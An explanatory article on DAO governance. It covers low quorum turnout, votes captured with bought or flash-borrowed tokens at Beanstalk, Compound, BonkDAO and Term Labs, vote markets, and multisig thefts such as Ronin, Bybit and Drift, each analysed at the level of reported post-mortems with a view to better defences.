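One of Uniswap's five votes missed the quorum. Large companies require much higher turnout and still reach it. Tesla, for example, requires half of its shares for a valid vote, and at a recent meeting about 2.7 billion of 3.2 billion were represented.

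DAOs have tried to make up for low turnout by delegating tokens from their own treasuries. According to Compound, about 8 per cent of its proposals missed the quorum in the year before it delegated 250,000 COMP to eight active participants. Average turnout then rose from 508,000 to 713,000 votes. The increase of 205,000 is smaller than the 250,000 votes the DAO had delegated, so it doesn't show that other holders became more active.

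Scroll, another network built on Ethereum, proposed using a wallet of 500,000 treasury tokens to abstain on every vote. Where abstentions count towards the quorum, this effectively lowers the quorum by 500,000 tokens. Arbitrum's members instead debated tying the quorum to the number of delegated tokens. This would have cut the quorum for constitutional changes from 217 million to 179 million tokens, with a floor of 150 million. One participant objected that the quorum would then fall whenever delegation fell, removing the pressure to recruit more voters.

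Under a Compound proposal, three members of a five-member council could approve changes to market settings on three networks. Each change would take effect after a short wait unless token holders cast 400,000 votes against it within three days. Lido and Frax already use similar procedures. These avoid deadlock, but when few people vote, changes go through instead of failing.

### Abracadabra changes its quorum

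Abracadabra issued a dollar token called MIM, and users once had more than $6 billion in the protocol. Holders of its SPELL token vote on Snapshot, and Abracadabra promises in *Governance* that "the team will implement" whatever they approve. The quorum was 3 billion votes. DefiLlama's *Magic Internet Money* lists a vote in December 2024 that drew 8.8 billion votes and two the following month that barely exceeded 3 billion. In June 2026, two voters with a combined 5.5 billion votes approved transferring the project to new managers. Abracadabra (2026) recorded the turnout as 184 per cent of the quorum.

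Less than four months later, a proposal to close the protocol went to a vote. According to the proposal, 22 million MIM were in circulation with $900,000 of usable backing, enough to pay holders about 4 cents on the dollar. The proposal received just over 100 million votes, a thirtieth of the quorum, and failed.

*Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026) describes the second attempt, in October. The proposal was the same except that its text declared a new quorum of 300 million SPELL, worth about $26,000. The stated reason was that only a little over 1 billion SPELL existed, too few to reach the old quorum. That supply figure is hard to reconcile with the 5.5 billion votes in June.

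Only two addresses voted, both in favour. The proposal's author cast 100 million votes, and had bought nearly all of the tokens behind them with money that came mostly from a wallet labelled as the protocol's treasury. The other 296 million votes came from that same wallet. Without those 296 million, the proposal would have missed even the new quorum.

Snapshot still shows the proposal as rejected because the site applies the old quorum, and the former team members who hold the keys to its settings could not be reached. The proposal passed only under a rule it had introduced itself. MIM holders, who stood to lose most of their money, had no vote unless they also held SPELL. Harrison notes that the plan didn't mention almost $9 million that had left the project in June and July, and one commentator called it "treasury looting".

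A Governor contract would not have executed this proposal, because it checks votes against the quorum already in force. But if there really were only 1 billion tokens, it would also have blocked every later proposal, including one to lower the quorum, and any money in its timelock would have been stuck. OpenZeppelin's module avoids this by setting the quorum as a percentage of the token supply, so the quorum falls when the supply does. Abracadabra had a fixed quorum and no way to change it on Snapshot. It could get around the deadlock only because people, rather than a contract, decided whether the vote had passed.

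## How have DAO votes been captured with borrowed or bought tokens?

A contract that counts tokens gives the same vote to someone who borrowed them a second ago as to someone who has held them for years. Attackers have used this to empty treasuries without stealing a key and often without finding a bug. They won votes under the DAOs' own rules, either by buying or borrowing enough tokens or by choosing a DAO in which almost nobody held any.

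### Beanstalk, April 2022

Beanstalk issued a token called the Bean, which was supposed to trade at one dollar. People who deposited Beans or certain related tokens received votes, and a successful proposal could run any code its author supplied. The contract ordinarily executed a proposal only after voting had closed, but an emergency rule let anyone make it execute a proposal immediately if the proposal was at least a day old and had two-thirds of the votes.

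On 16 April 2022, an attacker submitted two proposals to Beanstalk. According to gmhacker.eth's *Hack Analysis*, one sent the protocol's funds to the attacker and the other sent $250,000 worth of Beans to Ukraine's official address for cryptocurrency donations. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the attacker also disguised the harmful proposal as a donation to Ukraine. The developers later said they had found it "very strange" but had not realised an attack was in progress.

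The next day, with the one-day wait over, the attacker did everything else in a single transaction:

1. The attacker borrowed about $1.04 billion, nearly all of it in dollar tokens, through flash loans. These need no collateral, but the borrower must repay them within the same transaction.
2. The attacker converted the money into tokens that Beanstalk accepted and deposited them, which gave the attacker more than two-thirds of the votes.
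3. The attacker triggered the emergency path, and Beanstalk's contract ran the proposal and handed over its funds.
4. The attacker withdrew the deposit, converted it back and repaid the loans.

The lenders took no risk, because the network undoes the whole transaction, including the loan, if the borrower can't repay. The attacker risked only the transaction fee. Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. Much of the difference was in Beans, which lost 90 per cent of their value right after the theft.

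Researchers had already warned MakerDAO in February 2020 that someone could borrow enough of its governance tokens in a flash loan to seize about $500 million in collateral. That October, the project BProtocol used a flash loan to pass its own proposal at MakerDAO. BProtocol only wanted to speed up the process and stole nothing. MakerDAO added safeguards afterwards, but Beanstalk launched without them. Omniscia, which had audited Beanstalk, said that the code in use was not the code it had reviewed. Beanstalk's developers disputed this.

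### What an earlier snapshot would have changed

Beanstalk's one-day wait began when the attacker submitted the proposal and still had few votes. gmhacker.eth blames the theft on the lack of a delay between the decisive vote and its execution. But such a delay would not have been enough on its own. BProtocol voted with borrowed tokens, scheduled its proposal for later, and returned the tokens before the proposal took effect.

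A snapshot stops tokens borrowed in a flash loan from counting as votes, because balances from any earlier block, even the one just before, don't include them. If Beanstalk had counted votes using balances from 16 April, the attacker would have had only the small deposit required to make proposals, however much they borrowed on the 17th. After the theft, Beanstalk replaced its voting contract with a multisig run by community members instead of adding a snapshot.

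### Compound, July 2024

A snapshot forces attackers to hold tokens for longer than one transaction, so they must risk their own money or put up collateral for an ordinary loan. If they do, their votes count like anyone else's.

Attackers won a vote at Compound in July 2024 even though it took snapshots of voting power. Pahari and colleagues traced more than 680,000 COMP to 29 addresses that had collected them over the previous four months. About 560,000 came through four exchanges, chiefly KuCoin and ByBit. The attackers borrowed the other 118,089, about a sixth of the total, from Compound's own lending market.

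They made three proposals. The first two failed, and opposition fell with each proposal, probably because voters expected the next to fail as well. With 34 minutes of voting left, the third had only about 118,600 votes in favour, far below the quorum of 400,000. The other 82 per cent of its "yes" votes arrived over the next 26 minutes. The proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes.

All those votes came from tokens that the addresses already held at the snapshot. Because of the snapshot, defenders who noticed the surge in the last half hour could cast the votes they had but couldn't gain more by buying or delegating tokens. The public ledger gave little warning because it showed what each address held, but not that the same people controlled 29 of them. Members of Compound's forum suspected the attackers of having about 325,000 tokens, less than half the real number.

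The attackers did most of their buying on exchanges run by companies. Before the attack, Feichtinger and colleagues had measured how many governance tokens were for sale on the two largest decentralised exchanges in March 2024. For Compound, the supply came to only about 15 per cent of the votes cast in an average ballot, which might have made it seem difficult to buy so many tokens. They warned that the figure was a lower bound because it left out company-run exchanges.

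Compound's members later appointed a vetoer. Pahari and colleagues think the attack would probably have failed if Compound had extended voting when a quorum was reached late, or had accepted only "no" votes at the end of the voting period.

### BonkDAO, July 2026

BONK began as a dog-themed joke token on the Solana blockchain, but by 2026 its DAO held a treasury worth more than $20 million. On 30 June, someone submitted a proposal for a "Sowellian" system of governance. Protos' *Single address votes 99.9% to drain BONK treasury of $21M* notes that the proposal contained just two instructions, one to add some metadata and the other to send 4.4 trillion BONK to a particular address. On 6 July, the last day of voting, a single address cast 882 billion votes in favour, just enough to reach the quorum. Only six other addresses voted. The contract then sent the tokens, worth $21.2 million.

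The German news site BTC-ECHO reports that the votes cost about $4 million. Protos cites the analytics firm Chainalysis, which traced $8 million worth of tokens that one wallet bought on exchanges or borrowed. The lower figure fits the number of votes, since 882 billion BONK were worth about $4.2 million at the price implied by the treasury's value. The wallet may have acquired more tokens than it needed, or the two sources may have counted different transfers.

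BTC-ECHO argues that the seven-day wait helped the attacker by giving them time to prepare. The address does seem to have kept acquiring tokens while the vote was open, which suggests that BonkDAO took no snapshot at the start. A snapshot on 30 June might have excluded some of these tokens, but the attacker could have bought first and proposed afterwards, as happened at Compound. The more than 18,000 other members also had a week to read two instructions and vote against them, and hardly any did.

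### Term Labs, August 2026

Term Labs, which developed the lending market Term Finance, also ran vaults that pooled depositors' money and lent it out. Depositors could veto changes only after converting their vault shares into a separate voting token, and almost none did. According to Rekt's *Term Labs*, an anonymous article that reconstructs the theft from the public ledger, an attacker deposited about half an ether in the main ether vault and converted the shares. This gave the attacker 0.4852 of the vault's 0.5352 voting tokens, or 90.7 per cent. In five USDC vaults, the attacker had all or nearly all of the votes.

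A deposit created new votes, so the attacker didn't need to buy any from anyone. The rules required a majority and a turnout of at least 5 per cent, and voting lasted just over six days. Those settings are ordinary, but someone with nine-tenths of the votes can meet both thresholds alone.

The proposal was titled and worded like the routine notices that let depositors veto a change. Of its 17 instructions, the first three removed the seven-day delay on the vault's transactions and authorised a program that the attacker controlled. The others recalled the vault's money from its borrowers and moved it to the attacker. The delay offered no protection because the attacker could remove it in the same proposal. Compound's timelock, by contrast, has a minimum delay of two days.

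On 23 August, the attacker executed the proposal within seconds of being able to and emptied the USDC vaults 22 minutes later. The total loss was about $8.5 million. Nexus Mutual's *Term Finance Governance Takeover* reports that more than an hour after the theft, the largest depositor in the ether vault converted 2,837 shares into votes, almost 6,000 times as many as the attacker had used. If that depositor had converted them before the vote, the attacker would have had less than 0.02 per cent of the total. Late conversions by depositors still pushed the attacker below half the votes in two of the USDC vaults and protected two smaller ether vaults.

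Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M* (2026) puts the attacker's spending at $951. Anmol's *Term Labs $8.5M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026) gives the sum as roughly half an ether, which was worth closer to $1,200 at the prices in The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026). Anmol's article also finds that the attacker did not steal a key or break the vaults' core code.

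Term Labs has said less than these outsiders. On the day of the theft, it confirmed "a governance exploit impacting Term vaults" without giving the cause or the amount. It later closed the affected vaults to new deposits and revoked the voters' powers. OneKey's *Term Labs Says Affected Vault Fixed-Rate Lending Positions Have Been Restored* relays Term Labs' finding that the main lending contracts were unharmed. But DeFiprime's *Term Finance* points out that only Term Labs can explain why an address with no special role could propose such far-reaching changes.

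### When capture pays

Capturing a vote is profitable if the value within reach exceeds the net cost of the votes. The net cost is often much lower than the purchase price, because an attacker can sell the tokens afterwards or return them to a lender. Let V be the value the attacker can take, s the chance of success, C the money put into votes, r the share of that money the attacker gets back, and F the fees and interest. The expected profit is

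sV − [(1 − r)C + F].

The part in square brackets is the net cost. The table compares C with V for four cases. For Compound, Pahari and colleagues give the votes in tokens rather than dollars.

| Case | Money put into votes (C) | Value within reach (V) | V for each dollar of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beanstalk, April 2022 | $1.04 billion, borrowed for one transaction | $182 million | $0.18 |
| Moonwell, March 2026 | $1,800 | $1.08 million | $600 |
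| BonkDAO, July 2026 | $4 million or $8 million | $21.2 million | $5.30 or $2.65 |
| Term Labs, August 2026 | $951 to $1,200 | $8.5 million | $7,100 to $8,900 |

The Block reports that an attacker bought tokens to push a proposal that put $1.08 million at risk at Moonwell, another lending protocol.

The Beanstalk attacker got nearly all of the money back, so r was close to 1 and the net cost was little more than the loan fees. Beanstalk still looks safe in the last column because the votes were worth almost six times as much as the assets they controlled. A DAO that compares its treasury with the market price of its votes can therefore badly underestimate the danger if anyone can borrow the votes.

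BonkDAO's attacker would have profited even if the voting tokens had become worthless. BONK fell by more than 10 per cent but did not become worthless. The fall also reduced V, because the stolen treasury was also in BONK, and selling 4.4 trillion BONK would push the price down further.

An attacker who is certain to win can profit whenever a DAO's treasury is worth more than the net cost of a majority. BTC-ECHO concludes from the case that a DAO is vulnerable once its treasury is worth more than five times the cost of a majority, but that threshold is too high. It would be right for an attacker who expected to fail four times out of five and to recover nothing from the tokens.

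Feichtinger and colleagues suggest leaving a DAO's own tokens out of V, since an attack is likely to wreck their price. They compared the value of the rest of each treasury with that of all delegated tokens, because anyone who holds more tokens than have been delegated can delegate to themselves and almost certainly win. Ampleforth had the highest ratio among the DAOs they examined in March 2024, with other assets worth about five times as much as all its delegated votes. Gitcoin was next at 41 per cent. Ampleforth is also one of the seven DAOs that Pahari and colleagues consider open to an attack like the one on Compound. But the tokens for sale on the two decentralised exchanges equalled only 9 per cent of Ampleforth's delegated votes, so a buyer would have driven the price up long before reaching a majority.

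Even a DAO with a small treasury can be unsafe, because a vote may control more than the treasury. The attacker who took over Build Finance in February 2022 used the DAO's power to create new tokens and sold them into trading pools for the equivalent of $470,000. At Yuan Finance, someone who had bought 4 per cent of the supply did much the same and took about $280,000. Hifi, a lending protocol, had almost no treasury in March 2024, but three addresses each held more of its tokens than all of its voters combined had delegated, and nobody had the power to cancel a proposal. Any of the three could have delegated its tokens to itself and taken control of whatever contracts the DAO governed.

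### What 28 incidents have in common

Feichtinger and colleagues collected 28 incidents on four blockchains and sorted them by method:

| Method | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Controlling enough tokens (bought, borrowed or already held) | 14 |
| Exploiting people or the websites they vote through | 9 |
| Exploiting faulty code | 9 |
| Bribing voters or buying votes | 4 |

The numbers add up to more than 28 because eight incidents combined several methods. At Synthetify, for instance, an attacker bought more tokens than the three largest holders had and then submitted over 20 meaningless proposals in two months. Nobody else voted on them, which showed the attacker that no one was watching. The attacker then hid the theft in another proposal, which passed unopposed in October 2023 after a seven-day voting period.

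The survey also covered audits, in which outside experts check a DAO's contracts before or after launch. Almost all the serious problems these audits found were faults in the code. An auditor who tests only whether the voting contract counts votes correctly would have no reason to object to what happened at BonkDAO.

Half the incidents involved control of tokens, and low turnout makes it much easier to capture a vote this way. Feichtinger and colleagues examined 26 DAOs of different sizes and found that, on average, holders used only 5 per cent of all tokens in a vote. In the DAOs that required delegation, delegates voted with about a third of the delegated tokens. At average turnout, an attacker would therefore need a little over 5 per cent of the supply to outvote everyone else, unless more holders voted to stop them.

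Indexed Finance, a portfolio-management protocol, had been largely dormant since a theft in 2021, but its contracts still held some valuable tokens. On 16 November 2023, an attacker spent ten hours buying voting tokens, submitted a proposal to take control, voted for it and then sold the tokens. One of the founders urged token holders to oppose the proposal, and they narrowly defeated it. The rules allowed anyone to cancel the proposal once the attacker had sold the tokens, but no one did.

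Six days later, a second attacker appeared with more tokens than the first, too many for the opposition to outvote. But the members had already put forward a defensive proposal that would have locked the money away forever. The second attacker had bought the tokens after the snapshot for that proposal and couldn't vote on it, so here the snapshot helped the defenders. Neither side wanted to destroy the money, so they negotiated through messages attached to Ethereum transactions, and the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000. Feichtinger and colleagues attribute the outcome to luck and an unorthodox proposal. The DAO later handed control to a multisig.

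Pahari and colleagues reviewed the same 28 incidents and classed ten as attacks made by acquiring tokens. Five of the ten failed, and in those cases, they write, a trusted party could veto or refuse certification.

These counts give a rough picture of the methods used, but not of how often attacks occur. The researchers found their cases in papers, news reports and social media posts and by asking experts, so the collection over-represents thefts that somebody noticed. It probably misses cases where a large holder quietly won a vote that suited their other investments.

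### Voting with other people's tokens

In all these cases, the attackers held the tokens they voted with, at least briefly, but others have voted with tokens that belonged to someone else.

Many people leave their tokens with an exchange, which holds the keys and can therefore vote with them. In early 2020, Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron blockchain, acquired 30 per cent of the tokens of Steem, a blockchain for social media. Steem's holders elect 20 operators, called witnesses, to run the network. The sitting witnesses froze Sun's tokens, and each side then tried to get its own candidates elected. Sun won, helped by exchanges that voted with tokens their customers had deposited. Those customers bore any loss in the value of their tokens but had no say in how the exchanges voted.

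In October 2022, the exchange Binance delegated some of its customers' UNI, which gave it votes in Uniswap. Binance called this an accident and said that it doesn't vote with users' tokens. Whether or not it was an accident, the safety of the customers' votes depended on the exchange's internal procedures.

Vote markets openly let people buy votes without buying the tokens. On Paladin Lending, holders put tokens into a pool and earn fees from customers who want the votes. A contract keeps the tokens and delegates their votes to the customer until the fee runs out. Because the customer never holds the tokens, they don't need to post collateral, as they would for an ordinary loan, and they lose nothing if the vote ruins the DAO. Feichtinger and colleagues found in 2024 that Paladin's pools were nearly empty and could not have supported an attack on their own.

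People also pay for votes directly. Projects that want rewards from Curve, an exchange, routinely pay holders of its voting tokens to vote to send them the rewards. In September 2021, a proposal at the lending protocol Venus offered $29 million in tokens to voters who supported handing control to a new team. The proposal passed, but the developers cancelled it.

Feichtinger and colleagues recount an argument by Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, that small holders have good reason to sell their votes cheaply. Suppose 10,000 people each hold $100 worth of tokens, which an attack would make worthless. If each thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that their own vote will decide the result, selling it costs them an expected 10 cents, so they would gain by accepting a dollar. A buyer could then get 5,001 votes for $5,001, and the sellers would together lose tokens worth more than $500,000.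 So spreading tokens widely doesn't make a DAO safe, even though it makes it harder for a few large holders to collude.

Delegates can also be cheap to bribe, because they often control far more votes than their own tokens carry and an attack costs them little. But most are known by name or by an established pseudonym, so they risk damage to their reputation and possibly prosecution.

Secret ballots discourage vote-buying in ordinary elections because the buyer can't check how the seller voted. On a blockchain, anyone can see how an address voted, so a contract can pay the seller once the vote is cast. But other members can also see an open vote market and respond to it. To avoid this, a buyer could use a Dark DAO, a term researchers used in 2018 for a vote-buying scheme that hides its participants and payments. Feichtinger and colleagues knew of none in operation, but other researchers had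 published working prototypes by 2024.

A voter could also sell control of the key itself. The voter could generate the key inside a sealed device whose program lets a paying customer vote with the key but never reveals it. The customer couldn't steal the tokens, and the voter couldn't break the deal by voting differently. The ledger would show only valid signatures from the usual address, so a group that identifies its members by their keys would find such an encumbered key very hard to detect.

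### Is it an attack if the rules allow it?

After BonkDAO lost its treasury, a pseudonymous adviser called Ogle asked, "isn't this just a functioning DAO?" The buyer had paid the market price for the tokens and followed every rule. The security researcher Taylor Monahan thought most people's gut reaction was to call it an attack, but that the term was loosely defined. She considered whether it was wire fraud a separate question. Protos, which reports both views, adds that most of the money went to a multisig that appears to belong to a new "BONK 2.0" DAO. If so, the buyer may have wanted to take over the project rather than cash out.

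Shareholders also buy votes to change how a company uses its money, and that is not theft in itself. Feichtinger and colleagues judge whether a vote is an attack by who benefits. DigixDAO's members voted to dissolve it and return its ether to all token holders in proportion to their holdings, which was worth more to them than keeping the tokens. On this view, that was not an attack, but it would have been if the majority had shared the treasury among themselves. By the same test, buying tokens for profit is not an attack if all holders benefit equally. In 2022, Yam Finance's token traded at $0.11 while each token's share of the treasury was worth $0.25, so buyers could more than double their money by voting to pay every holder the same amount per token.

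Pahari and colleagues define a governance attack more broadly, as any incident that different voting rules would have prevented, whether or not anyone broke the existing ones. This definition helps someone design a DAO, but it doesn't show whether the buyer did anything wrong.

By the first test, BonkDAO and Term Labs were both attacks, since the proposals took money from everyone and sent it to an address the proposer chose. The defence that members consented by not voting is much weaker for Term Labs, where the proposal imitated a routine notice and most depositors had never activated their votes, than for BonkDAO, where the transfer was openly visible for a week. A voting contract can't apply either distinction, because it counts the tokens supporting a proposal and doesn't check who would gain from it or what the voters understood.

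Buterin's objections apply to token voting itself. Feichtinger and colleagues list remedies that he and others have discussed, including strict limits on what a vote can change, voting power that doesn't depend on tokens, and making voters bear more of the consequences of bad decisions. Optimism has tried separating voting power from tokens by adding a chamber in which each recognised citizen has one vote. That prevents anyone from buying a majority on an exchange, but somebody has to decide who counts as a citizen, and citizens can still sell their votes.

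## How have attackers obtained enough signatures from multisignature wallets?

In most of the large thefts from multisigs, one weakness gave the attackers several signatures at once. If each key in a 3-of-5 wallet instead had an independent 5 per cent chance of being stolen, a thief would have only a 0.12 per cent chance of getting the three signatures needed. Nobody can buy a place on a multisig's list of signers, so the token purchases that emptied BonkDAO would not work against one.

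### Keys that one organisation controlled

Several of these thefts were from bridges, services that move tokens between blockchains. A bridge typically locks the original tokens on one chain and issues copies on another, so one set of keys comes to control large sums. The company Sky Mavis created the Ronin blockchain for its game Axie Infinity. Ronin's bridge released money when five of nine validators (the network's operators) signed.

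On 23 March 2022, attackers took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC from the bridge, worth about $620 million according to Fortune (2022). Ronin's post-mortem, *Back to Building*, explains how they obtained the five signatures they needed. They compromised one Sky Mavis employee and used that person's access to get into the company's systems. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, so the attackers needed one more signature. It came from a validator belonging to Axie DAO, a DAO associated with the game. In November 2021, when traffic was heavy, Axie DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended that December, but nobody revoked the permission, so anyone inside Sky Mavis's systems could still obtain the DAO's signature.

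Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, after a user could not withdraw money, according to Fortune's first report on the case (2022). The company had no proper system for monitoring large withdrawals. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for the North Korean state.

Sky Mavis first said it would require eight of nine signatures, which would mean that losing two keys could stop the bridge. By the time of the post-mortem, it had 11 validators and wanted more than 100 in the long run. Extra validators help only if Sky Mavis can't sign for them, as it could for Axie DAO.

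The Horizon bridge, run by the blockchain project Harmony, lost $100 million three months after the Ronin attack. It required only two of five signatures, and the security firm Halborn reports that the attackers stole two keys. In a statement quoted by Security Affairs, Harmony said that it had encrypted each key twice and that no single machine had access to more than one decrypted key. The attackers still decrypted several. Harmony stored the keys itself, so an intruder had to defeat only one organisation's defences. *FBI confirms that North Korea-linked Lazarus APT is behind Harmony Horizon Bridge* (Paganini, 2023) reports that the FBI blamed Lazarus and a related North Korean group.

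Multichain, another bridge, used multi-party computation (MPC), in which several servers each hold a share of a key and jointly produce a signature. On 21 May 2023, Chinese police took away Multichain's chief executive, Zhaojun. The authorities also confiscated his devices, according to Blockworks' *Multichain*. The rest of the team found they couldn't reach the servers. Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023) quotes the team as saying that all the servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account. The people who supposedly operated them had lost their access.

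It is less clear what happened to the money. The Block reports that engineers regained some access in June through information on Zhaojun's home computer. On 7 July, someone moved funds out of the bridge. Zhaojun's sister told the team that the cloud platform had recorded a login from Kunming, China. Two days after the withdrawals, she moved $220 million of the remaining assets to wallets she controlled, and the police then detained her too. Blockworks puts the unauthorised withdrawals at more than $130 million and reports that Multichain held both siblings responsible. Much of this account comes from the team, which relied partly on what the family told it, and it doesn't establish who made the 7 July transfers.

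If the team's account of the servers is right, Multichain had the weaknesses of a wallet with one key. Whoever controlled the cloud account could sign for everyone, and one arrest locked out the rest of the company.

### Signers who saw a different transaction

Attackers can trick a key's owner into signing the wrong thing without stealing the key. The lending protocol Radiant Capital required signatures from three of eleven signers. On 11 September 2024, someone posing as a former contractor contacted its engineers on Telegram and asked them to look at a report. The attached PDF carried malicious software, according to The Record's *North Korean hackers behind $50 million crypto heist of Radiant Capital*. According to Radiant's post-mortem, quoted in DSHR's Blog (2025), the attackers had compromised the devices of at least three core contributors and had probably targeted more.

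On 16 October, the three developers signed what they thought was a routine adjustment to the protocol. The Safe interface on their computers showed the correct details, but the malware sent a different transaction to their hardware wallets, which are small separate devices that store a key and sign with it. According to Halborn, the attackers also exploited the fact that transactions occasionally fail, presumably because signers wouldn't find it strange to be asked to try again.

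Radiant lost about $50 million. Mandiant, one of the security firms it hired, attributed the theft to a group within North Korea's military intelligence service. In June 2026, Radiant announced that it couldn't recover and would close, according to ThreatCluster.

Halborn points out that Radiant's list of eleven signers gave the attackers more people to target. If each key has an independent 5 per cent chance of being stolen, a thief has about a 1.5 per cent chance of getting at least three of eleven keys, roughly 13 times the chance of getting at least three of five. The longer list makes it almost impossible for the owners to lock themselves out, but it left Radiant with much weaker protection against theft.

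Four months later, attackers used the same kind of deception on Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, but through a supplier. Bybit kept most of its ether in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline, and regularly moved some of it to a hot wallet, which was connected to the internet. The cold wallet was a Safe that required three signatures, from a list of six according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025). On 21 February 2025, the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer to the hot wallet but gave the attackers control of the cold wallet. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, and the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts the loss at about $1.5 billion.

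The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) summarises an interim report by the security firm Sygnia, which traced the Bybit attack to altered code in the cloud storage behind Safe's website and found no compromise of Bybit's own systems. Another firm, Verichains, independently reached the same conclusion, according to DL News. Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), which the security company published on the day of the attack, before these findings, had supposed that the attackers infected several signers' devices, as they had at Radiant.

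Safe then investigated with Mandiant's help. According to its findings, quoted in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), a Safe developer downloaded a software project on 4 February, probably after someone tricked them into it. The developer was one of very few people with a high level of access. The attackers took over the developer's laptop and copied its session tokens, which are temporary credentials showing that a user has already logged in. The tokens let them get past Safe's multi-factor authentication. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* calls the attack a supply-chain compromise, because the attackers reached the victim through a supplier's product.

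Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct what the altered website did. It worked normally for every customer except Bybit. When a Bybit signer was about to approve a payment from the cold wallet, the site sent a different transaction to the signing device. After the signer approved it, the site restored the original details and attached the new signature to them. The next signer therefore also saw an ordinary transfer, even though the signature already attached was for the substituted transaction.

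The substituted draft was a delegatecall, which can alter anything in a Safe. It changed the stored address of the program the wallet runs. From then on, the wallet ran the attackers' program instead of Safe's, and the list of signers and the threshold no longer mattered. Curvegrid found that the attackers emptied the wallet within 13 blocks, or less than three minutes on Ethereum.

Bybit's signers trusted the website and signed without carefully checking the contents, as Rivas and colleagues conclude, but the contents were hard to check. A hardware wallet that displayed the draft transaction's fields would have shown an unfamiliar address, a long string of digits and a 1 instead of a 0 for the type of operation. The 1 meant a delegatecall, which wasn't proof of an attack because Bybit had made a legitimate payment that way on 14 January.

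Trail of Bits groups both cases with the theft of $230 million from the exchange WazirX in July 2024, where attackers also manipulated what the signers saw. The weak point varied, though. Clean laptops would have protected Radiant's signers but would not have been enough at Bybit, because the false information came from the genuine Safe website.

### Approvals collected in advance

Drift, a trading and lending protocol on the Solana blockchain, had a Security Council that controlled its most important settings. Any two of the council's five members could approve a change, and it took effect immediately. On 1 April 2026, attackers used two approvals to take over the protocol and drain about $285 million. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), published two days later, reconstructs the theft from the public ledger and Drift's own timeline.

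A signed Solana transaction normally expires within minutes because it refers to a recent block. People who sign offline or want to submit a transaction later can replace that reference with a stored number called a durable nonce. The approval then stays valid until whoever has authority over the number advances it, so a signer without that authority can't withdraw an approval alone.

The attackers had been preparing for weeks. On 11 March, they began creating their own token, and they traded it with themselves to make it appear to be worth about a dollar. Accounts on the ledger indicate that two council members had signed transactions with durable nonces by 23 March. BlockSec thinks the attackers tricked them through phishing or misleading requests, but it doesn't establish exactly what the two members saw.

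On 27 March, the council changed its membership and moved to a new configuration, which invalidated the approvals the attackers had collected. Three days later, the attackers seem to have had two approvals again. BlockSec suggests that the move may even have helped them, because signers expect unusual administrative requests during such a change.

On 1 April, Drift made a test withdrawal. About a minute later, the attackers took control of the protocol by submitting the two prepared transactions four Solana slots (about two seconds) apart. They then made the protocol accept their token as collateral, set an inflated price for it and relaxed the withdrawal limits. They deposited a large amount of the token and withdrew real assets in 31 transactions over about 12 minutes.

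The two council members still had their keys, and BlockSec found no fault in Drift's contracts. BlockSec wrote its analysis before Drift had published a full post-mortem and did not name a culprit.

A Safe signature doesn't expire either, but the wallet's ordinary payments advance a shared counter, which eventually invalidates any unused signature. Each durable nonce is a separate number, so the council could keep approving other transactions for months without affecting the approvals the attackers had stored.

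### A threshold of 100 signers

Chainflip, a service for exchanging tokens between blockchains, had a much higher threshold. It split its signing key among 150 validators, required 100 of them to take part in each signature and replaced the key every three days. In November 2026, an attacker still took about $12 million with a transaction validly signed with that key. Molly White, who documents such incidents on the website *Web3 is Going Just Great*, reports that Chainflip had "identified the mechanism of key exposure" and prevented similar attacks, but had not published its findings.

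The attacker almost certainly didn't steal 100 shares in 100 unrelated break-ins. Even a thief with a 50% chance of stealing each validator's share would get 100 or more of the 150 less than once in 30,000 attempts. If replacing the key also made the old shares useless, the thief had to collect enough shares within three days. A flaw in software that every validator ran, or one operator with access to many validators, would be a more plausible explanation. Chainflip has not yet explained what happened, so both are guesses.

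The table compares the official threshold in each case with what the attackers actually had to compromise.

| Case | Signatures needed | Loss | What the attackers compromised | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022 | 5 of 9 | $620 million | One company's systems, which also gave access to a fifth key | North Korea (FBI) |
| Harmony, June 2022 | 2 of 5 | $100 million | Keys that one company stored | North Korea (FBI) |
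| Multichain, July 2023 | Shares on several servers | Over $130 million | Apparently one cloud account | Unclear |
| Radiant, October 2024 | 3 of 11 | $50 million | Three developers' devices | North Korea (Mandiant) |
| Bybit, February 2025 | 3 of 6 | $1.5 billion | One laptop at a supplier | North Korea (FBI) |
| Drift, April 2026 | 2 of 5 | $285 million | Two signers' approvals | None in BlockSec's analysis |
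| Chainflip, November 2026 | 100 of 150 | $12 million | Unpublished | None published |

Radiant and Drift are the only cases in which the attackers clearly had to target enough signers individually to meet the threshold, and Drift's threshold was two. The Bybit attackers also deceived three signers, but they did it with one altered website.

### The arithmetic of a shared weakness

Suppose that all five signers of a 3-of-5 wallet use the same website to read transactions, and that attackers have a 2 per cent chance of using it to deceive everyone. Let c be that chance, and let P be the chance that the attackers get enough keys one at a time. If the two are independent, the total chance of theft is

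c + (1 − c)P.

When each key had an independent 5 per cent risk, P was about 0.12 per cent. With c at 2 per cent, the total is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012, or about 2.1 per cent, which is roughly 18 times P. The 2 per cent is only an illustration, but any plausible value of c would be much larger than P.

Moving to 4-of-5 reduces P from 0.12 to 0.003 per cent, but the total risk of theft falls only from 2.1 to 2.0 per cent. No threshold can bring it below 2 per cent, because an attacker who uses a website to deceive all five signers can get five signatures as easily as three. Moving to 4-of-5 would also make the owners more likely to lock themselves out.

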